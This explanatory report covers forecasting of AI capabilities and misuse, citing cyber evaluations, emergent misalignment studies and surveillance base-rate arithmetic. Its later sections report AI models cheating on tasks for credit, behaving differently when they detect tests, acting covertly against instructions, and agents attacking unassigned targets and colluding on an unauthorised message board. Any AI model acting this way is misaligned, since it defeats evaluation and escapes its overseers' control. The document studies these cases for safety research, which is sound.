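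The experiments in the paper support this account. GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual when Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of marking it right or wrong. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

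Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. Models' scores also jumped on tasks that only required choosing a category, with no chain of steps. Although the loss on a task improved before the score did, they could not use it to predict when the score would rise.

Later work partly supports them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer closely tracked computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. The share fell to 40 percent once the researchers took the wrong options into account.

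Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because a model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 percent but raises that of one wrong answer from 10 to 35, it gets the question wrong. Giving partial credit did not restore the lost predictability.

So scoring probably explains much of the suddenness, but that is not enough to predict when an ability will arrive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Michaud and colleagues proposed another possibility in 2023, recounted in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026). They suggested that a model learns separate skills one at a time, the most common first, and that the smooth average hides many small jumps.

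Researchers have had some success at forecasting jumps in ability in very small language models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 such models and recorded when each formed an internal component that precedes the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The timing of this component predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability, typically about 15 percent of the training run in advance. But the method requires a specific ability with a known precursor inside the model, and researchers are unlikely to find such a precursor soon for something as broad as helping to plan an attack.

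### Why a gradual gain can still matter suddenly

Strict scoring, which gives no credit for a partly completed task, is often the right way to measure the potential for misuse. An attacker who relies on an AI agent for everything gets little from an attack that stops one step short, so smooth improvement in each step produces a sudden jump in the agent's usefulness to that attacker.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test much like the worked example. It simulated a company network and designed a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the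 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of steps suggests steady progress, but the number of completed attacks went from none to three in ten.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. In the simple model above, a 30 percent chance of finishing corresponds to about 96.3 percent success at each step, and a 60 percent chance to about 98.4 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. These per-step figures are rough because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can sometimes retry a failed one.

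Ten attempts are also so few that luck alone could produce a difference between three and six. The improvement was probably real, though, because in three of ten attempts the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before. In the later joint British and American evaluation, the best systems were getting close to the end on average.

These results do not show that the models could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network had no active defenders, the agents started with access to it, and actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty.

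A skilled attacker can do the steps that an AI agent fails at, so each extra step the agent completes saves that person some work. As agents improve, the jump in what an attacker can do is steepest for those with no skill, because they can't complete the steps the agent fails at.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern: people with AI were ahead on nearly every step but no more likely to finish all the core tasks. If newer models raise success at each step a little further, the number of beginners who finish could rise quickly, even though the mid-2025 result looked reassuring. A lack of manual skill could still limit how many finish.

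### Abilities that appear after a model is finished

A developer can test a model carefully before release and still miss what people will later get it to do, partly because users discover better ways of asking. Wei and colleagues describe one such method, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It looked useless or even harmful at first because it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a researcher who had tried it on a small model would have had good reason to give up on it.

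More computing power during use can also reveal abilities. AISI let agents use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and found the agents were still making progress at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore get further than AISI did with the same model.

Developers also keep training models after the first, most expensive stage. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements come increasingly from this later training and from using more computing power when a model runs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a further shift toward gains from whole systems that combine models with tools and the environments they work in. A forecast based on the size of the next model would miss much of this improvement.

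People can misjudge a model's abilities when two versions share a name, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that people who found the model no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking were often looking at tests of an early version. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

Later tools and training can add to a model's abilities, so a test score is better evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot. This is most troubling for open-weight models, because the developer cannot undo a release and must decide on it before anyone knows what abilities will be added.

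### When the tests stop working

Forecasters need accurate measurements of current AI systems to predict the abilities of the next one, and those measurements are becoming unreliable for the most capable systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the best-known measure, a model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

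In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated by getting the credit for a task without doing it as intended. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
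| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle range is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person puts on boots.

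None of the three rules for scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a capable model. METR had to rely on other test scores and the long-term trend to get some idea of what the model could do.

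AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks has a different limit. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If two models pass every task, the test can't show which is more capable, even if the difference is large. AISI can still compare models by limiting each to 2.5 million tokens per task, but it says this understates what they can do.

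Measurement problems also affect the law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that the Act leaves technical experts to decide what those capabilities are. The experts are supposed to use benchmarks and similar tools, which are least reliable for the models the rule is mainly meant to cover.

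Even once an AI system is in use, it can be hard to tell whether an ability has jumped. Epoch AI counted serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, just after those organisations and others got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools.

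### Where forecasts have missed

Even a careful forecast can go out of date within months, as AISI's estimates did. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. In one year, the first rate would multiply the length by nearly three and the second by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not say whether progress had sped up or these two models were exceptions.

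Experts in general seem to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was doing so substantially. This is some reason to expect faster progress than experts predict, but treating it as a rule would be risky, because benchmarks can improve faster than real-world usefulness and people may overcorrect after a series of surprises.

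Some forecasts have been too high. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. Meserole (2026) reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that the leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of that year. Anthropic later reported a score of 93 percent for Mythos.

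Meserole cited this forecast in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, as evidence that the new models' hacking abilities should have surprised nobody. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which is supported by companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He also pointed out that AI agents had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024, in growing numbers.

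Epoch AI reached a different conclusion after combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Scores on the index had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Meserole and Epoch disagree less than they seem to, because Meserole's examples are about general programming and finding flaws, while Epoch's index mostly measures the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch agrees that earlier models were already very good at finding them. An error of seven months is modest for a technology forecast, but it could matter a great deal to people preparing defences. An agency that had expected this level of ability in a year, and planned around that date, would have had only five months to prepare.

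### The steadier overall trend

Overall progress has been much easier to follow than any one ability. Gadre and colleagues, cited in Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 paper, found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at single tasks. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate of the doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

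This is good evidence that AI progress as a whole is not a series of sudden surprises. A forecaster who extended the trend would have correctly expected much more capable systems in 2026. But AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Even a correct forecast of average progress would not tell us which abilities will come first.

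That uncertainty matters more for violence than for mass surveillance. Cheap models can already read a population's messages, but an unskilled attacker may still need one more AI ability to complete a plan. AI hacking ability is also unusually well measured, while the tests of help with violence described earlier each cover a single period, so forecasters have no comparable trend to extend.

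## Why a very capable system may act in ways its testers did not see

Even if testers knew all of an AI system's capabilities, they would not know how it will act in every situation. They see a small sample of its behaviour, in situations they have chosen, and people who misuse the system will put it in others. Some researchers argue that testers can never fully predict the behaviour of a system more capable than they are.

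### The argument in principle

The argument began as a problem for novelists. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that careful authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where machines become more intelligent than people.

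*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict every decision could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. Testers rarely need to know every action. They can find out whether a system will help plan a murder by running it and watching what it does, without reproducing its reasoning.

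The usual reply to the argument comes from chess. The programmers of IBM's Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew its moves would be aimed at winning, and they could predict the result of a game better than any single move. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities a human observer would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer is equally unsure of both programs' next moves but expects very different results. A surprising move by Deep Blue should worry its opponent, because the program's search has probably found something the opponent missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

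This reply depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers specified its aim, whereas a language model's aims, if it has any, come from training that its developers only partly understand. Yampolskiy quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that forecasters could predict a superintelligence's effects from the values of the people who create it, but that works only if its creators succeed in giving it those values. Unless observers know that the creators succeeded, they cannot tell whether a surprising action serves the user's aim or some other one.

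Knowing a system's aim may not be enough to predict its actions either. In Krook's example of the agent told to make money, the user could have predicted that it would look for profit, but not that it would set up a pyramid scheme.

### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Testers can also miss behaviour simply because it is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one query out of a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent queries is:

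1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

Suppose a system acts harmfully in one of every million queries. Testers who run 10,000 queries have about a 1 percent chance of seeing this happen, but a billion queries from the public would produce about 1,000 cases. The testers would need to run roughly three million queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. If they see none in 10,000, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, or 300,000 cases in a billion queries.

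In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such risks from small tests. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. A model can answer the same query differently each time. If it refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and gives the dangerous answer once, the query has an "elicitation probability" of 0.1 percent. A single test would probably show only a refusal, so their method measures this probability instead.

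Larger sets of queries tend to contain worse ones. Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large enough *n*, a transformed version of *p* rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

−ln(−ln *p*) ≈ *a* + *b* × ln *n*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extend the line. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 works one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The line then gives:

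| Number of different queries | How often the worst one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 time in 60 |

Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see only refusals.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and compared forecasts made from small samples with results from larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were within that range. The range is wide, since a forecast of 1 percent would count as a success if the true value were 9 percent. But the forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, only 34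 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

The method helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it has not been shown to work at the scale of a popular chatbot. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most 1,000-fold, and going from 10,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating 100,000-fold. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but a real attacker who is refused tries something else.

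### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often train a finished model further on a narrow task, which is called fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that this can change behaviour far beyond the task. They trained GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the examples mentioned neither. Someone who tested only the model's coding would have missed this change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the flaws as educational.

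The effect is real but less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that the best-known rate, 20 percent, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these two models to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

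Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Careful developers can test for the problem during training, but a criminal who alters an open-weight model is less likely to do so.

The broad effects of fine-tuning may also be predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model's internal representations of 822 questions were to those of the training examples before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Another AI model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones. Still, the result suggests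 that a developer who has the training data can work out which questions are likely to get malicious answers, but outside testers seldom have that data.

Researchers have produced similar effects with bad medical advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even unpopular tastes in art and music. They still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three possible explanations. Training may strengthen a malicious character the model had already learned to imitate, the model may pick up the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself may favour broad changes over narrow ones.

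Remedies for misbehaviour can make what remains harder for testers to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies made misbehaviour rarer, but it still reappeared in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts. A tester who never tried those contexts could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked completely.

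### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when the software detected an emissions test. A language model could learn to behave similarly without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and training rewards good behaviour in test-like situations.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. Then:

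true rate of misbehaviour = rate seen in tests ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and misbehaves in 0.1 percent of all tests, its true rate of misbehaviour when it does not think it is being tested is 1 percent. If it recognises every test, testers will see no misbehaviour, however common it is elsewhere.

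In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests rather than real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. Models did better when the transcripts showed agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well over a year old, and newer models may be better at this.

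Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often when it thought so. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

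Evaluation awareness could make a model look more cautious about misuse than it is. The model might refuse a researcher's obviously staged request for help with an attack but answer a real attacker whose message looks ordinary. It might also help a real attacker because it mistakes the request for a harmless exercise.

### Agents that do what nobody asked

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

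METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident shows the limits of the chess reply. OpenAI could have predicted that agents in a test would try to score well without foreseeing that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack another company. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this behaviour either, because much of it depended on communication between agents.

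Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of a test. In July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute has since measured similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill, as the older model may have tried in more runs and failed. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, so the results do not show how often the released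 version would do this.

Less capable agents can also be unpredictable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In the first, Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, and tried to contact the company's security team when told it was a computer program. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Users found it easy to manipulate.

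### What surprises mean for people who misuse AI

An agent that exceeds its instructions is risky for a criminal to use. It could attack someone the criminal never chose, attract the attention of police, or let an intended victim talk it into stopping. These risks might deter a careful fraudster, but they would matter less to someone who wants to kill many strangers and does not care who else gets hurt. They also matter less when a person only asks the system for advice, because that person decides whether to act on it. Unpredictability therefore protects the public only in some cases, and it could make an attack worse than the attacker intended.

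A government that uses AI for mass surveillance will see even rare failures every day. If it screens 80 million people's messages once a day, and the system makes a particular serious mistake once in a million screenings, about 80 people a day will suffer from it. A ruthless government may accept that, but it has more to fear from rare failures in armed machines or in systems that guard its leaders. Loyalty tests would not remove that fear, because a system might recognise a test and behave differently in a real crisis.

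### Whether an obedient system is more dangerous

More obedient systems would make many of these surprises less likely, but they would also serve bad users more reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this objection for hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system might take power from humanity if it does not share its operators' goals, but if it does share them, the operators might use it to dominate everyone else. They trace the simplest version of the worry about operators to Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned system by definition tries to do whatever its operators want.

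Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this definition is not enough to establish the trade-off, because a system could be aligned with the interests of everyone it might harm instead of those of its operators. It would then have no reason to help one person dominate the rest. They base their own argument for the trade-off on how developers train systems in practice. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes its dangerous answers more useful. The same methods let a developer, or a government that coerces a developer, give a model harmful aims.

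One objection is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is itself a form of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a little further training can easily undo refusals, and that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. The second reply is true but has limited practical use, because companies will not sell unhelpful models. Of two equally helpful models, the one that refuses more reliably poses less risk of misuse, at least while its developer controls access to it.

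A very capable agent might resist misuse on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this possibility but doubt that developers will aim for it, since customers want assistants that do what they ask. Many safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning people can correct or redirect them. A dictator who seized a corrigible system could redirect it too, but a system that resisted the dictator might also resist a legitimate government trying to fix a dangerous fault.

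Whether more obedience is safer overall depends on which danger is greater. Let *c* be the chance that a system does what its operator wants, *m* the chance that the operator would use it to cause a catastrophe, and *u* the chance that it causes one if it does not follow its operator. Then:

chance of catastrophe = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

Raising *c* makes a catastrophe less likely if *m* is smaller than *u*, and more likely if *m* is larger. If one operator in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe and one uncontrolled system in 100 would, an obedient system is safer. If the operator is a ruler already planning mass repression, an obedient system is probably more dangerous. Reliable refusals lower the risk because they reduce obedience only when the request is harmful.

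Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend measures that could reduce both dangers, including less competition between developers to be first, independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability and identity checks on customers. They also favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Publishing a model's weights, however, could reduce one danger while increasing the other. Testing the model cannot show how many people would misuse it, because that depends on the people who control it, not on the model.

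## Why the people who misuse AI are hard to predict

The people who seriously misuse AI are hard to predict because they are very few, hide what they do, change their methods when something blocks them, and may read the forecast and respond to it. Car crashes are easier to forecast. An insurer can predict next year's crashes fairly well from last year's because there are many of them, police and insurers record most of them, and drivers do not crash differently because of the forecast.

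### Opponents who react

Attackers change their behavior in response to efforts to detect them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that attackers can buy the same antivirus software as everyone else and study its updates to see what it now detects. The researchers also expected attackers to use AI to learn from experience and adjust their tactics. Chatbot users have adapted with much less effort. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first.

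A test of a safeguard can overstate how much harm the safeguard prevents, because attackers who are refused may get help elsewhere. If a filter denies help to 80 of 100 would-be attackers, and half of those 80 get help from another system, the filter has kept help from only 40. Some who switch will end up with a worse tool and may do less damage, but the company that refused them usually doesn't know where they went, so it cannot calculate that benefit.

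Criminals try to leave no trace, whereas accidents tend to leave wreckage and an owner who has to explain it. Even when a crime is obvious, AI's part in it may not be. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI, but warned that it might be hard to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation. In a survey they cite, 62 percent of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That prediction would have been hard to check a year later for the same reason. Publicly known cases mostly involve people who were careless or did not expect to survive, so forecasters know least about careful criminals.

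Tech Against Terrorism's tracker collects public cases, but AI companies hold much of the other evidence, and each company sees only its own users. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) finds little or no integrated assessment of how terrorists use the most advanced models, and proposes a shared system in which companies and governments would pool, check and pass on evidence of misuse. The technology industry already has a shared database for recognising terrorist images and videos, but it focuses on content, not on suspicious ways of using a model.

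Heath runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he may benefit from more work of this kind. But his account helps explain why scholars still disagree about whether AI has made terrorists more dangerous. The scholars lack the evidence that companies hold, and Heath thinks the scholars' disagreement is one reason companies and governments have not done more to assess the threat.

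Serious attacks are also too rare for researchers to detect a trend quickly. If 12 attacks involving AI happen independently over two years at a constant rate, eight or more of them will fall in the second year about 19 percent of the time. A rise from four attacks one year to eight the next may therefore not mean that the danger has grown. A single attack could also have more victims than all the others combined, and a short record may not include one that large.

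Publishing a warning can change what happens. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described what would happen if nobody developed adequate defences. If an attack they feared never happens, the warning may have helped prevent it, or the danger may never have been great. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, was one of the report's 26 authors. Anthropic's Claude models were later among the most cautious in tests of whether AI models would help with violence, but nobody can say how much the report contributed to that.

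Warnings can also give people ideas. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaida wrote that the group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that the weapons were easy to make. Forecasters can leave out dangerous details, but that makes their reasoning harder for others to check. Brundage and colleagues listed as an open question how people who test AI systems can share what they learn without teaching attackers.

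### Picking out dangerous users

A company that cannot forecast how many of its users will become violent might try to identify them individually. Take a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning an attack. Its detection software catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else:

planners flagged = 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119

innocent people flagged = 1,199,999,880 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

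share of flagged people who are planners = 119 ÷ 1,200,119 ≈ 1 in 10,000

All four starting figures are assumptions. The number of users is plausible for a very popular chatbot. The number of planners is an illustration, because nobody knows the real number. The 99 percent is probably too high, because developers can test such software only on the few attackers they know about. Future attackers may write differently, especially if they know about the software.

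Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption changed | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Planners among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The software catches every planner | 120 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| There are 1,200 planners | 1,188 | 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| The software wrongly flags one innocent person in a million | 119 | 1,200 | 1 in 11 |

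Because there are so many innocent people, wrongly flagging fewer of them changes the result enormously, while catching the last 1 percent of planners hardly changes it.

A second review can also help a lot. If it recognises 95 percent of the remaining planners and clears 99 percent of the innocent people, it leaves about 113 planners and 12,000 innocent people, or one planner in every 107 people. An equally accurate third review would leave 107 planners and 120 innocent people.

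The gains are smaller if reviewers repeat the software's mistakes. If the second review clears only 90 percent of the innocent people, about one in 1,100 of the people left is a planner. To do better, reviewers need new information, such as whether someone has bought a weapon, and they would have to intrude on many innocent people to get it.

The workload depends on how often the software makes new mistakes. At five minutes each, 1.2 million reviews take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 60 full-time employees. But if the software scans everyone daily and flags a different 1.2 million innocent people each time, the company needs 12,500 reviewers working eight hours every day.

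The same software would be far more useful for checking people whom somebody has already reported. If relatives and teachers report 10,000 people, of whom 100 are planning an attack, it flags 99 of the planners and only about ten of the others, so about ten of every 11 people it flags are planners. This is a good reason to use it to help specialists with existing cases, but it does nothing to find an attacker whom nobody has reported.

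A government searching for dissidents has the same problem, though it is somewhat less severe because dissidents are usually more common than people planning a massacre. In a country of 80 million people with 8,000 protest organisers, the software would flag 7,920 organisers and about 80,000 other people. Only one flagged person in 11 would be an organiser, and police would have to investigate the rest or punish them without cause.

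Officials can hide this problem by redefining "dissident" to include anyone who has complained about the government. Many of the 80,000 would then count as correct results. Police can often check whether someone was planning a bombing, but officials largely decide what counts as disloyalty. A government may never find out how inaccurate its software is, particularly if it silences the people who could tell it.

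### How forecasts from 2018 and 2020 have fared

The scenarios that Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018 came largely from a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, where experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism discussed possible attacks and defences. The report covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so a scenario that never happened is not a failed prediction. Comparing the scenarios with later events still shows what well-informed people could and could not imagine.

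In the main physical scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make that a government ministry uses. The robot is placed among the ministry's own, cleans the building, and explodes when it recognises the finance minister, killing her. No well-documented killing resembles this. The report also described one person attacking with many autonomous drones, and swarms of robots carrying out coordinated attacks. Criminals do use drones, but Europol's scenarios still place the move to swarms in 2035.

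The political scenarios came closer to real events. In one, a man called Avinash, angry about corruption, writes online rants and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. China's police platform in Xinjiang was already flagging people for investigation in 2017, before the report came out. When Avinash objects, the officer replies, "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy." But Avinash has good reason to argue. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, as in the example of the protest organisers, most of the people it flags are innocent.

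The report also predicted realistic fake videos of political leaders. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after people reported it, according to the World Internet Conference.

Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, took a more structured approach. They collected ideas from research, news and even fiction, then invited 31 people from universities, companies, police and government to a two-day workshop in February 2019. The participants looked up to 15 years ahead. In small groups, they compared possible crimes on four qualities: the harm to victims, the benefit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The researchers averaged the groups' rankings and gave each of 18 crimes a score:

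score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + benefit to the criminal)

To score highly, a crime had to be both feasible and damaging. The scores were relative, because the researchers adjusted each quality so that the average crime scored zero. The ranking could therefore stay the same even if all 18 crimes became ten times as common. The researchers regarded crimes within the same band (high, medium or low) as comparably worrying, so differences within a band mean little.

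Fake audio and video of real people ranked top, and later evidence supports that ranking. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded criminals using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. Personalised phishing was also in the top band. AI-assisted scams have become common, but it is unclear how many are personalised.

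The same band included attacks with driverless vehicles. There seems to be no well-documented example yet, but the 15-year period the workshop considered runs until 2034. The group put cyberattacks in the middle band when they were carried out by AI systems that learn from experience, partly because participants were unsure whether criminals could manage them. That ranking now looks too low, because in November 2025 Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large-scale cyberattack that used Claude Code, its programming assistant.

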